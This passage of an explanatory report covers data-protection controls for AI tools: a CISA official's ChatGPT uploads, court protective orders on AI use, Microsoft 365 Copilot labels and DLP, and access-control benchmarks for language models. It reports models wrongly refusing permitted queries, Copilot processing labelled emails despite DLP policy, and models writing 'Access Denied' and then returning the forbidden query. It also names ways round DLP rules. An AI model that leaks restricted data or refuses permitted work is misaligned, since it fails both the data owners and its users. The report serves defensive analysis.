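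DHS's 2023 policy allowed employees to enter only public information into chatbots, but it seems to have relied on training for compliance. Software enforced the later block, which applied regardless of content. Enforcing the content rule with software would have let Gottumukkala use ChatGPT while keeping marked files out of it.

The alerts came from data loss prevention (DLP) tools, which look for sensitive content leaving an organization and can block or report it. Here they seem only to have reported it. TechRepublic's account doesn't make clear whether the sensors reacted to the words "for official use only", the website or something else. CISA hasn't explained which "DHS controls" it had in place, and the alerts may have been those controls. The alerts let officials discover the uploads and question the person responsible, which a printed marking could not have done. But an alert that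 follows an upload can't retrieve the text, so Grassley's question about contacting OpenAI matters. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI receives whatever users enter in the public version and may use it to improve answers for other people.

### The case for leaving some discretion

An FOUO marking alone doesn't mean that software should have blocked a file. Under the 2004 directive, any DHS employee or contractor can apply the marking to information in eleven categories, some of them broad, such as information that could be sold for profit. A marked document doesn't have to show who applied the marking or when it should end, so a reader who thinks the marking is wrong may not know whom to ask. Other agencies had their own labels, and by 2008 the federal government had more than 100 markings and handling procedures for sensitive unclassified information, according to DHS's *Private Sector SBU fact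 sheet* (2009). A filter would have to interpret all of them, and it would treat a harmless page with an old stamp like a real secret, while a person who knows the subject can often tell the difference.

Bans also have a drawback if staff respond by using tools that nobody monitors. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* cites a survey by the security company BlackFog in which 49% of workers admitted to using AI tools at work without approval, often sharing sensitive data with free versions. The survey is weak evidence of how many workers share restricted documents, because BlackFog is a vendor with an interest in the problem, the answers are self-reported, and the 49% counts everyone who used an unapproved tool, whether or not they gave it restricted documents. Bans may plausibly drive staff to unapproved tools, but the figure can't show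 this because it doesn't compare employers that ban chatbots with employers that allow them.

An exception may also serve a real need. The head of a cybersecurity agency could have good reasons to try a widely used AI product, and public ChatGPT may have been better than the government's own chatbot for some tasks. Gottumukkala's reason isn't public, though Grassley asked for it. It is harder to think of a reason for uploading FOUO documents in particular if he could use DHSChat, which accepted them. It is unclear whether he could, because at its launch DHSChat was open to all staff at DHS headquarters but only to selected pilot users in ten of the department's agencies.

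Granting the exception seems easier to defend than making it as broad as it apparently was. CISA could have limited it to unmarked documents, or let Gottumukkala override a warning if he gave a reason, which someone would then review, as hospitals do with emergency access to patient records.

### Courts set conditions on the tool

American courts have faced the same question, and several have answered it by regulating the tool. In a civil lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. A judge can issue a protective order that lets a party stamp sensitive documents "Confidential" and allows the other side to use them only for the case. The stamp is a sharing label, but unlike a TLP label, it can be enforced by a court.

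Most protective orders don't mention AI, so it is unclear whether uploading a document to a chatbot counts as disclosing it. Texas Lawyers' Insurance Exchange's *Don't Let AI Violate the Court's Protective Order* (2026) warns lawyers that a court may treat an upload as disclosure to a third party, even if the lawyer only wanted a quicker summary. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) similarly leaves unclear whether entering an AMBER report into a hosted model counts as sharing it.

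The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas dealt with the question in detail in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*. The plaintiffs live within three miles of a chemical facility in Kansas City and say that its emissions made them ill. The original protective order already required any party that wanted to use an AI tool on confidential documents to notify the other parties and give them a chance to object. The party also had to use the tool in a secure environment, prevent it from training on the documents unless the tool served this case alone, and delete all confidential information when the case ended.

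The defendants asked the court to extend these rules to every document produced in discovery, including those not stamped "Confidential". Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed on 25 March 2026. The notice must be in writing and come before the party uses the tool, according to *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (Mealey's, 2026).

The plaintiffs objected that the change would raise their costs and restrict their speech. They also argued that uploading unstamped documents to a chatbot could hardly do more harm than posting them on a public website, which the order allowed. Mitchell replied that they had not tried to estimate the extra cost and could still publish the documents or give them to the press. She rejected the comparison with a website because a widely used AI tool could gather information in one place on a new scale, and nobody could effectively get it back.

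It is a little odd that a party may publish an unstamped document on a website but may not paste it into an open chatbot, since an AI company could presumably collect it from the website afterwards. The evidence was also thin. The defendants provided no statement from a security expert, and Mitchell accepted their claim that deletion from an open tool is practically impossible largely because the plaintiffs never answered it. Her stronger argument is that companies would be tempted to hand over less or black out more if the other side could upload everything to a public chatbot. Companies in large lawsuits hand over huge numbers of documents, many of them irrelevant.

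The defendants worried that they might hand over confidential papers unstamped by mistake. The original order would have allowed such papers to be put into a public chatbot. The amended order prevents this by extending the rule to all documents, whether or not they are stamped.

### Which tools count as open

The Kansas court calls a tool "open" if it is public and takes in and learns from what users submit, whether or not its software is open-source. A model with freely available code that runs on a law firm's own computers would normally be closed.

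National Law Review's *Consider Secure or Closed AI Systems* (2026) describes *Jeffries* and *Velez v. OnePlus*, a June 2026 order from a federal court in New York that gives a fuller definition. The order defines a "Public Generative AI Platform" as any publicly accessible or commercially hosted AI service that may retain what users submit, train on it, use it to improve the service, show it to human reviewers or disclose it to third parties. The parties may not give such a platform any confidential material, or a summary or paraphrase of it. The restriction therefore still applies when the information appears in new text, as originator control was meant to ensure.

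The New York order permits closed systems, such as self-hosted models and private enterprise versions of commercial products. Such a system must have reasonable safeguards and must not train models for outsiders or let unrelated third parties see the documents. This permission can conflict with the order's ban. Read literally, the order bans a commercially hosted service that keeps prompts for a month, because it retains information, yet the same service could meet every condition for a permitted system. A cautious lawyer would choose a service that retains nothing.

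A third order shows how a condition on the tool affects someone without a legal department. Archie Morgan, who is suing his former employer for discrimination, represents himself and uses AI to prepare his case. Both sides wanted an AI clause in the protective order but disagreed about the wording. Morgan proposed allowing any "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms of service ruled out training and human review. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, found this too vague and thought the company's version was over-engineered to match its own contracts with AI providers. She wrote her own clause, under which nobody may submit confidential information to an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider to store or use it for training, forbids disclosure to third parties except where the service can't work without it, and gives the user the right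 to have it deleted. Any third party that receives the information must accept equally strict duties, and the user must keep written documentation of these terms.

| | *Jeffries* | *Morgan* | *OnePlus* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents covered | Everything produced in discovery | Confidential only | Confidential only, including summaries and paraphrases |
| Training on the documents | Only by a tool used exclusively in the case | The provider's contract must forbid it | No training of models for outsiders |
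| Before uploading | Notify the other parties in writing and let them object | Have the contract terms in writing | Have a good-faith basis to believe that the contract forbids such training |
| Deletion from the tool | When the case ends | On request | Not among the conditions for permitted tools |

*Jeffries* gives the other side the most control of the three, because that side learns of the tool in advance and can object. *Morgan* requires better evidence from the user but lets the user assess it alone. *OnePlus* requires only a good-faith belief about the contract's terms on training. That requirement is easy to meet, and a claim to have met it is hard to disprove.

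The law firm Fredrikson contrasts *Morgan* with a stricter order in *Fiorito*, which bans the use of generative AI platforms for confidential information altogether. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California judge declined in May 2026 to add AI clauses to the court's model protective order because his standing order already had provisions on AI tools, according to eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026).

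### Return and deletion

When a legal case ends, recipients of confidential documents normally return or destroy them, and a side that hands over a privileged letter by mistake can demand it back. With paper, this means finding the copies, but deleting a file stored by an AI tool isn't enough if the provider has already trained a model on it. Training changes the model's internal parameters, and nobody can easily remove one document's effect on them.

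The orders therefore restrict training before they require deletion. *Morgan* forbids training outright, so the right to deletion only has to cover stored copies. *Jeffries* allows training if the tool is used only for that case, but when the case ends, the parties must destroy the information that went into the tool. The surest way to comply would be to discard the trained model as well.

Public ChatGPT, as described in the reports about CISA, would fail these tests. Gottumukkala would have needed a contract that excluded training and allowed deletion, and under *Jeffries* he would also have had to announce the tool beforehand. Grassley asked about several of the same points, but only half a year after the uploads.

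### What the conditions cost and who checks them

Dominguez Braswell admitted that her clause would, for now, exclude most or all of the cheap mainstream AI tools. Business accounts with the right terms may cost more than someone like Morgan can pay, or be available only to organisations, while large law firms already have them. She accepted this because of the risk to confidentiality, and because Morgan could still use any AI tool for work that didn't involve uploading confidential information. She also warned both sides against stamping too many documents "Confidential". That warning seems important for labels generally. Overusing a label does limited harm when it only advises the reader, but more when it determines which tools people can use, because each unnecessary stamp then stops them from using tools they should have been able to use.

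These orders all leave the party to judge whether a tool qualifies, so none of them is system-level enforcement. But the judgement is narrower than the one DHS left to Gottumukkala, because the party can check whether a contract forbids training instead of having to form an opinion about whether a colleague or a company "needs to know". An organisation could check each contract once, list the acceptable tools and have its network block labelled files from going to any others. The provider could still break the contract, and the orders don't give anyone the right to inspect what it does with the data.

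Past uploads are even harder to check. Morgan appeared to have given confidential documents to an AI tool, and he refused to name it, arguing that his choice of tool was part of his protected legal preparation. Dominguez Braswell accepted that the law can protect what a person without a lawyer writes with an AI system, even though the provider receives a copy, because the provider isn't that person's opponent. But Morgan had not shown how the tool's name alone would reveal his strategy, and V2X needed the name to find out whether its information was at risk. She gave him ten days to disclose it and V2X another ten to tell the court whether it wanted any further remedy.

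## Microsoft 365 Copilot and sensitivity labels

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams and has its own chat window, Copilot Chat. Before it answers, it can search the user's mailbox and the company's files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents that a search step adds to its input. The protective orders in the previous section left each party to judge whether an AI tool was safe enough for confidential documents. A company that has bought Copilot has already made that judgement, and software then determines which documents Copilot may use for each employee.

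Sensitivity labels are part of Microsoft Purview, a set of products for data protection and compliance. An administrator creates the labels, such as Public, Internal and Confidential, gives each one a priority number and chooses what it does. Some labels only show their name and add a footer to the page. Others also encrypt the file and limit what each reader may do with it. Users can't tell from a label's name which kind it is. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) warns administrators that a file can be labeled Highly Confidential even when no rule for Copilot refers to that label.

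### One request, step by step

Suppose Ruth's company stores its files in SharePoint, and she asks Copilot Chat what the company knows about the supplier's break-in.

Copilot runs the prompt with Ruth's permissions. Microsoft states that an item can appear in an answer only if the user already has permission to open it, and that the language model doesn't use stored company data that the user can't access. Copilot therefore avoids the problem of an assistant that searches everything through one account with broad access.

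Next, Copilot checks the file's encryption. If a label encrypts a file, the encryption specifies each reader's usage rights. The VIEW right lets Ruth open the file, and the EXTRACT right lets her copy text from it. She needs both for Copilot to return the file's contents, presumably because a summary is a kind of copy. If she has only VIEW, Copilot may give her a link to the file but won't summarize it, and she can't use Copilot when she opens the file in Word.

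The last check is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule. Administrators can use it to stop Copilot from processing files and emails with certain labels, even for people who are allowed to read and copy them. Copilot leaves the blocked content out of its answer but may still list the file's name among the sources. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, shows the message that tells users organizational policy kept some relevant content out of the answer. The message includes a link that companies can now point to their own guidance.

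In simplified notation, for a user u and a document d:

Copilot may use d for u ⇔ u may view d, and u may copy from d, and no DLP rule names label(d)

For an unencrypted file, the second condition follows from the first. Suppose the search has five candidates for Ruth's answer:

| File | Ruth may view | Ruth may copy | DLP rule names its label | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier's report | yes | yes | no | Copilot summarizes it |
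| Lawyers' memo on suing the supplier | no | no | no | Copilot doesn't mention it |
| Outside investigator's findings | yes | no | no | Copilot may link to it |
| Notes on a suspected employee | yes | yes | yes | Copilot may name it but doesn't use its contents |
| List of exposed passwords, unlabelled | yes | yes | no | Copilot summarizes it |

The password list is probably the most dangerous of the five, and it passes every check.

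### What each check leaves open

Copilot checks only the permissions of the person who asks. If Ruth forwards the answer to Owen, Copilot doesn't check Owen's permissions. Channel Agent, a related product, has a similar gap by design. It answers questions inside a Teams channel, where all members can read the reply. It checks that the person asking has the EXTRACT right, but Microsoft acknowledges that it doesn't check the other members, so it could summarize a file that some of them can't open. If Ruth asked about the break-in in a channel that Owen belongs to, he could read a summary of the report without her forwarding it. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off. As of April 2026, its documentation also stated that DLP rules couldn't keep labelled files out of the agent's summaries.

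Usage rights are stricter, but many labels grant EXTRACT. The default permission level for a new encrypting label is Editor, which includes it. Outlook's Encrypt-Only option also grants recipients EXTRACT, but Do Not Forward doesn't. People always keep every right over what they encrypt, so usage rights can't stop Copilot from showing it to them. Copilot in the Edge browser can also use an encrypted page in the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the company uses DLP in Edge. Copilot can't read files protected by Double Key Encryption, which Microsoft intends for a company's most sensitive data.

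The most serious limitation for a sharing label may be that Copilot recognises only its own organisation's labels. If the supplier marks its report Confidential in its own copy of Purview and emails it to Ruth, neither Copilot nor a DLP rule at Ruth's company can use that label. Somebody there has to apply one of the company's own labels first. The supplier therefore still depends on the recipient to translate its restriction, as when an analyst enters a TLP report into OpenCTI. Encrypting the report without granting the EXTRACT right would probably serve the supplier better, since Copilot generally honours that right however it was applied to the file.

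DLP rules also have gaps. The rule for labelled items doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025, and a change to a rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. The rule also doesn't scan files that users attach to a prompt, so Ruth could download the notes on the suspected employee, which the rule covers, and upload them to Copilot Chat. Because this takes a deliberate step, the rule still prevents most accidents, but it doesn't stop a user who is determined to get a summary.

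Microsoft has closed some other gaps this year. At first the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, so it didn't apply to a labelled document on a laptop. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), Microsoft announced that it would extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a user keeps them, and by July Microsoft (2026) listed the change as launched. In September Microsoft (2026) was still developing the same protection for Cowork, its more autonomous assistant. By early November the rules covered Cowork, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) on the blog Information security and compliance.

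### Labels on the files that Copilot writes

The Bell-LaPadula model would stop Copilot from writing secrets into a less protected file. Copilot instead applies the source file's label to the new file. Word has done this since early 2024 when a user drafts a document from a labelled one, and PowerPoint and Outlook also support it. The release notes of 1 July 2026 announced the same for files that Copilot itself generates, such as a finished report requested in the chat window. *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026) explains that such files did not previously inherit a label automatically.

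The rule is short:

label(new file) = the label with the highest priority among the sources

If Ruth asks for a briefing based on an Internal memo and a Highly Confidential report, the briefing becomes Highly Confidential, with that label's encryption and footer. Kusenberg, a consultant, tried this with documents about a fictional company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation about them into a Word report, and the report was labeled Highly Confidential without him opening the label menu. Copilot also wrote that the document had kept its classification, but Kusenberg checked the label in Word because, as he points out, a model's statement about a label isn't evidence that the label exists. This was a single test, and he didn't trace how the software chose the label.

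Copilot doesn't assess whether the new text is sensitive. A briefing that takes only an office address from the Highly Confidential report gets the same label as one that reproduces all of it. This errs on the side of caution, and it works well for labels ranked from public to secret.

It works less well for labels that name different audiences. Ines, who is both a responder and an account manager, may read the incident report and the price list. Suppose the report's label, "Confidential: Response", has priority 6 and lets only responders decrypt the file. The price list's label, "Confidential: Sales", has priority 7 and admits only account managers. Ines asks Copilot for a briefing that combines them:

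| | Label | Priority | Who can decrypt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | Confidential: Response | 6 | Ruth, Ines |
| Price list | Confidential: Sales | 7 | Owen, Ines |
| New briefing | Confidential: Sales | 7 | Owen, Ines |

Only Ines should be able to read the briefing, but the priority rule lets Owen decrypt it, including whatever it contains about the break-in. If the two priorities were swapped, Ruth could read the prices instead. ADEPT's similar rule was safe because anyone cleared for the highest level was also cleared for the lower ones. Sensitivity labels are also ranked in a single order, but the people allowed to read documents with a higher-priority label may not all be allowed to read those with a lower-priority one. A company that often combines such documents could create a separate label for the combination, but someone would have to apply it by hand.

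Users can override an inherited label, or remove it if the company doesn't require every file to have one. OpenCTI similarly lets an editor change a marking without asking the source. An inherited label replaces a manually chosen label that has lower priority, although other automatic labelling in Purview doesn't replace manual labels.

Sometimes Copilot can't apply the label, for instance because the administrator hasn't made it available to the user. If Copilot is adding text to an existing document, it enforces the label by leaving the text out. If it is generating a whole file, it only notifies the user and relies on them to resolve the problem before sharing or storing the file. Some material also has no label to pass on, because a label on a Teams team or SharePoint site doesn't extend to the items inside it. A summary of messages from a Confidential team therefore shows no label.

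Inheritance can't keep Copilot from processing a document, because Copilot works out the new label from the sources it has used, after the model has received their text. Only the earlier checks can prevent the processing. If the answer stays in the chat window, there is no new file to inherit a label. Copilot displays the highest label among the sources next to the answer, but Kusenberg describes this as a notice to educate the user. Ruth can read "Confidential: Response" above the summary and still retype the summary in a message to Owen.

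The two controls therefore suit different documents. The responders need Copilot's help with long incident reports, and a DLP rule for those reports would block that help, so it makes more sense to let Copilot read them and label what it writes. DLP suits documents that the company has promised to keep away from AI tools, because letting Copilot read them would break that promise even if the summary were labeled accurately.

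### Fault CW1226324

Microsoft (2025) announced the DLP rule for emails in June 2025 and planned to make it generally available that August. The rule failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat began to summarize emails labeled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite DLP policies set up to exclude them. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and, in an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, attributed it to "a code issue". Inboxes seem to have been unaffected, but TechRadar notes that Copilot presumably got whole threads, since sent replies often include the messages they answer.

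The Stack reconstructed the dates from Microsoft's alerts to customers:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 January | Start of the fault, according to a later alert |
| 3 February | Microsoft logs the fault, identifies the code issue and starts to deploy a fix within three hours |
| About 10 February | Microsoft dates the fault back to 21 January |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting a subset of affected users |
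| 19 February | Some customers confirm that the fix works, and Microsoft expects to finish soon |

TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected customers by 20 February. Microsoft took almost two weeks to log the fault. It then started the repair quickly, but some customers waited about two weeks more for the fix. The date of 21 January may mark a faulty update or only the first complaint, in which case the fault is older. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many customers or emails were involved. Its first alert described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", and The Stack suspects that this mild wording is why hardly anyone noticed the fault until BleepingComputer reported it two weeks later.

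Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and other outlets that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" and that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". It also admitted that the behaviour did not match the intended design, which excludes protected content from Copilot.

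The first part of Microsoft's reply concerns only the user's permission to read the emails, which was never in doubt because she had written them and they were in her own folders. Microsoft is probably right on that point, at least for what Copilot showed directly to the user. But Copilot also needed permission to process the emails. The customer had refused that permission, and Copilot processed them anyway. The policies remained intact only in the sense that nobody had changed the settings. The software did not apply the third condition in the rule above to the two folders.

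The second permission can matter even when the user wrote the email herself. Suppose Ruth sends the company's lawyer a labelled email about the break-in and a week later asks Copilot to draft an update on the supplier for Owen. The draft could include a sentence from that email, and she might not remember where it came from. A lawyer under a complete ban like the one in *Fiorito* could sensibly use a DLP rule to comply, but during the fault Copilot could have broken the order even while showing her only her own emails. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed trust boundaries within organisations, and Microsoft didn't answer.

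Of the three checks, only the DLP rule could have excluded the sent emails and drafts that the fault affected. Usage rights can't hide these emails from their author's Copilot, because someone who encrypts an email keeps the EXTRACT right to it. The permission check can't hide them either.

Commentators disagree about how much the bug reflects on the product. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365 for administrators, called it an "embarrassing security glitch" in The Stack. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026), published on his site Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, dismissed the idea that Copilot leaks confidential information all the time, since all software has bugs and Microsoft fixed this one promptly after a slow acknowledgement. Harry Mylonas, a governance specialist for Amazon's cloud, told The Stack that a customer's security is only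 as strong as the provider's latest code push. Both views seem right. One bug in two folders is a poor reason to give up labels, but it shows that a policy can be correct and still not be enforced. In Bertram's tutorial, administrators ask Copilot the same question before and after they switch on a rule and compare the answers. A company could repeat that test every week with a harmless decoy email in Sent Items, which would have given it a good chance of noticing this bug before Microsoft's alert.

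### Oversharing

These checks don't help if the permissions are wrong. Oversharing means that more people can open a file than anyone intended, so the access check passes when it should fail. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around losing her job in February. Every step follows the access rules. Brenda has permission to view the file, perhaps because someone once shared the whole site with all staff. The words "Don't Share" in the file name are meant for human readers, and access checks don't use them.

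Such files were available before Copilot existed, but finding them took effort. If a company has 200,000 files that every employee can open, someone who checks a hundred an hour would need 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, to check them all. Ordinary search is faster, but the employee has to suspect that something is there and guess the right words. With an assistant, anyone who asks an ordinary question can be shown an overshared file without looking for it. Brenda asked about her goals, and Copilot selected the restructuring plan because it was relevant to her question.

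It is hard to say how often this happens. Michael Bargury told Fortune that his company had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who shouldn't have had access to it, but the article gives no number and names no customer. Bargury also has a commercial interest, as co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells software for monitoring AI agents and raised $125 million in August 2026. He argues, more convincingly, that companies built their permission systems on the assumption that friction would deter curious people, while agents don't get tired or frustrated. Microsoft, which would have reason to play the problem down, calls oversharing one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* cites a Gartner survey in which 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or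 more because of oversharing, though this measures how worried companies are rather than how many files have leaked.

Microsoft advises companies to clean up oversharing in stages. They should first look for risky sites: those that have oversized audiences, are open to everyone except external users, contain folders that no longer inherit the site's permissions, are inactive, or have no owner. Next, they should hide sensitive sites from Copilot with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery and exclude sensitive content with DLP. They should correct the permissions only after confirming in the audit records that Copilot no longer brings up the restricted material. Purview runs a weekly assessment of oversharing risks by default, and Microsoft (2025) is adding assessments of individual items and a way to disable many overly broad sharing links at once.

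The order makes sense because hiding a site is much faster than working out who should have access to it. But the interim measures change only what Copilot uses. An employee who could already open the restructuring plan can still open it if she finds it herself. In effect, files are as hard to find as they were before Copilot, and once it stops producing embarrassing answers, the company may be tempted to leave the permissions as they are. The last step is also the hardest to automate. Software can report that 5,000 people can open a file, but someone who knows the file has to decide whether they should, and a site without an owner has no obvious person to ask.

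### Sensitive files without a label

DLP could keep an overshared file out of Copilot's answers, but only if the file has a label that a rule specifies. A file that nobody protected properly is quite likely to be unlabelled too, and DLP lets unlabelled files through, as OpenCTI does with unmarked objects.

Microsoft's DLP rules for prompts search what the user types for sensitive information types, which are recognisable kinds of data such as credit card and passport numbers. This check works without labels. Under such a rule, Ruth can't type a customer's card number into Copilot, but Copilot may still summarize an unlabelled spreadsheet that contains thousands of card numbers.

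One remedy is to label more files. Purview can automatically label up to 500,000 files a day per customer, so a company with 20 million files would need at least 40 days.

The other remedy is to check the contents of files directly. Microsoft announced new DLP controls for the data that Copilot and local agents use at its Ignite conference in November 2026. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes one that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview has classified them as sensitive. Microsoft estimates that the preview and general release will both come in January 2027. According to *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026), from the blog Information security and compliance, attachment scanning is also planned, but files that users upload or link in a prompt will remain unscanned until it is released.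 A month earlier, the same blog had advised readers to treat Microsoft's roadmap dates as planning signals rather than commitments.

The planned control would catch the spreadsheet of card numbers if Purview has classified it. Old files may be a problem because many have sat untouched while the classifiers improved. Microsoft plans a recurring refresh that reclassifies such files, also due in preview in January. Brenda's restructuring plan is harder to catch. It might contain only names, dates and job titles, so a company would need a classifier that recognises a document's subject. Better classifiers also change which files existing rules match, so *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* recommends that companies retest their rules for unexpected blocks and new gaps.

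## Experiments that leave the access decision to the model

Anyone who read Brenda's restructuring plan would have known, even without a label, that most employees shouldn't see it. Several groups of researchers have tested whether a language model can make that judgement, a form of recipient discretion in which the recipient is a program. The model either has the restricted data in its input or can answer from its training. It is also given the role of the person asking, and decides whether to answer.

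The model can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful disclosure gives a user information that her role doesn't permit her to see, and a wrongful refusal withholds information that she is allowed to see. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between them, so a model that refused everything would score well on a test in which most requests are forbidden.

### Adding roles to two collections of databases

Klisura and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments, testing models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Permissions for tables and columns are exact, so a program can determine the correct decision for every request and compare it with the model's.

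The researchers started from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases that come with questions and correct queries. They moved the databases to PostgreSQL, a common database system, and wrote four roles for each:

| Role | What it may read |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Everything |
| 2 | Some of the tables |
| 3 | All tables, but only selected columns |
| 4 | A few non-sensitive tables and aggregated data |

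This produced about 19,600 test queries for 153 Spider databases and 35,800 for 80 BIRD databases. In simplified notation, for a query y and a user u:

y complies ⇔ u may read every table in y, and u may read every column that y uses

The model should answer if a query that the policy allows can answer the question, and otherwise refuse. It sees the policy and the table and column names, but not the data. The results therefore measure the model's judgement rather than how much data got out. A wrongful disclosure in this experiment is a forbidden query, which a database with working permissions would still reject.

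### A join that touches a forbidden column

In an example from the paper, a company has a table of employees and a table of departments. A user asks for the average salary in each department. The obvious query joins the tables, matching each employee to a department by department number, and then averages the salaries.

| Column | Purpose in the query | May the user read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
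| employee.department_id | Match employees to departments | yes |
| department.dept_id | Match employees to departments | yes |
| department.name | Name each group | yes |
| employee.salary | Compute the average | no |

A query is forbidden if it uses even one forbidden column. The user asked only for averages, but the database has to read every salary to compute them, and in a department with one employee, the average is that employee's salary. The user would be allowed to use the same join to count the employees in each department.

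A model that had to decide on access and write the query in one step wrote the forbidden query. A second model checked that query against the policy and rejected it because it included the salary column.

### Prompting, checking and fine-tuning

Klisura and colleagues compared three designs. In the single-step design, one model receives the question, the user and the policy, and either writes a query or refuses. In the two-step design, a model writes the query without seeing the policy, and a verifier, also a language model, decides whether the user may run it. The third design uses a model that was fine-tuned (trained further) on examples, about half of which required a refusal.

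The paper reports the precision and recall of refusals:

recall = correct refusals / all forbidden requests

precision = correct refusals / all refusals

For prompts without worked examples, the table shows the share of forbidden requests that got through (1 − recall) and the share of refusals that were mistakes (1 − precision).

| Model | Databases | Forbidden requests let through, single-step | Same, two-step | Mistaken refusals, single-step | Same, two-step |
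| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | Spider | 29% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | Spider | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Spider | 42% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | Spider | 44% | 16% | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 24% | 5% | 35% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | BIRD | 6% | 5% | 36% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | BIRD | 17% | 7% | 49% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | BIRD | 39% | 13% | 50% | 23% |

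The verifier usually helped, most of all with the weaker models. But GPT-4o-mini appears to have been the verifier in all these runs, so Mistral's large improvement may have come mostly from GPT-4o-mini making the decision in its place. When Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider, it stopped 95% of the forbidden requests, but almost half of its refusals were mistakes.

Adding a verifier can also make results worse. DeepSeek-R1 let through more forbidden requests on Spider with the verifier than without it. When the prompts included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini had a higher F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) alone than with a verifier on both collections.

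Fine-tuning gave the best results on the dataset used for training. After training on Spider, Mistral allowed 7% of forbidden requests on that dataset, and 6% of its refusals were mistakes. On BIRD, which was not used in training, it allowed 19% of forbidden requests, and 44% of its refusals were mistakes. A company that fine-tunes a model on its current databases could therefore see many more errors when it adds new databases.

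Most errors came on partly permitted requests, such as joins between an open table and a restricted one. The models reliably handled requests that were clearly permitted or clearly forbidden. Some answers from smaller models began with "Access Denied" and then gave the forbidden query anyway. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) describes a similar failure in a newer test with 21,502 queries, where a model could apply the policy correctly in its reasoning and still end with a query that broke it. Fei and Yang also note that a model can break the policy while answering a permitted question, if its query uses a forbidden column it didn't need.

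### Longer policies and combined permissions

Klisura and colleagues also sorted the BIRD policies by length. GPT-4o-mini had worked examples in the single-step runs but not in the two-step runs.

| Average policy length | Forbidden requests let through, single-step | Same, two-step | Mistaken refusals, single-step | Same, two-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,700 characters | 8% | 5% | 28% | 14% |
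| 8,000 characters | 12% | 6% | 40% | 33% |
| 22,700 characters | 31% | 3% | 42% | 47% |

The paper separately reports 33% "leakage" for the two-step design with the longest policies, and concludes that detailed policies overwhelm the verifier. This is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.974, which means that only about 3% of forbidden requests got through. The leakage column seems to count wrongful refusals instead of leaks. For both GPT designs, its figures closely match the share of all requests that the system wrongly refused, if 36% to 39% of requests were forbidden. If the column does count refusals, long policies made the verifier refuse too much, while the single-step model disclosed too much. The paper calls the single-step model the most stable of the three designs, but for a company worried about leaks it looks like the worse of the two GPT designs.

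Models also perform worse when permissions are combined. Klisura and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a 2025 benchmark of invented company permissions in which the model must choose between full access, partial access and rejection. Easy cases involve one permission, medium cases three and hard cases five. Averaged over the three answers, the single-step F1 was 0.29 on easy cases and 0.20 on hard ones. Adding a verifier raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. In the medium and hard cases, the single-step model granted full access to almost none of the requests that deserved it.

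### Learning the roles from examples

A model can also learn who may ask what without seeing a written policy. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) invented two companies with 20 roles each. In one, the chief executive supervises everyone directly, and in the other, four department managers come between the chief executive and the rest of the staff. They trained each model on 6,000 requests, each paired with a role and the correct decision.

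For one version of the data, the researchers used a clustering program to divide Dolly, a public collection of instructions, among the roles. Some of the decisions counted as correct in this version would probably puzzle a human too. For the other version, GPT-4.1 mini wrote requests to suit each role.

They compared small classifiers, larger language models that answered only true or false, and language models that wrote a full answer or a refusal. The most accurate system on each version was a classifier of one of the first two kinds:

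| | Dolly requests | Invented company requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate system | ModernBERT Large | Llama 3.1 (8B), true or false |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| Forbidden requests granted | 18.9% | 25.2% |
| Permitted requests refused | 4.7% | 2.0% |
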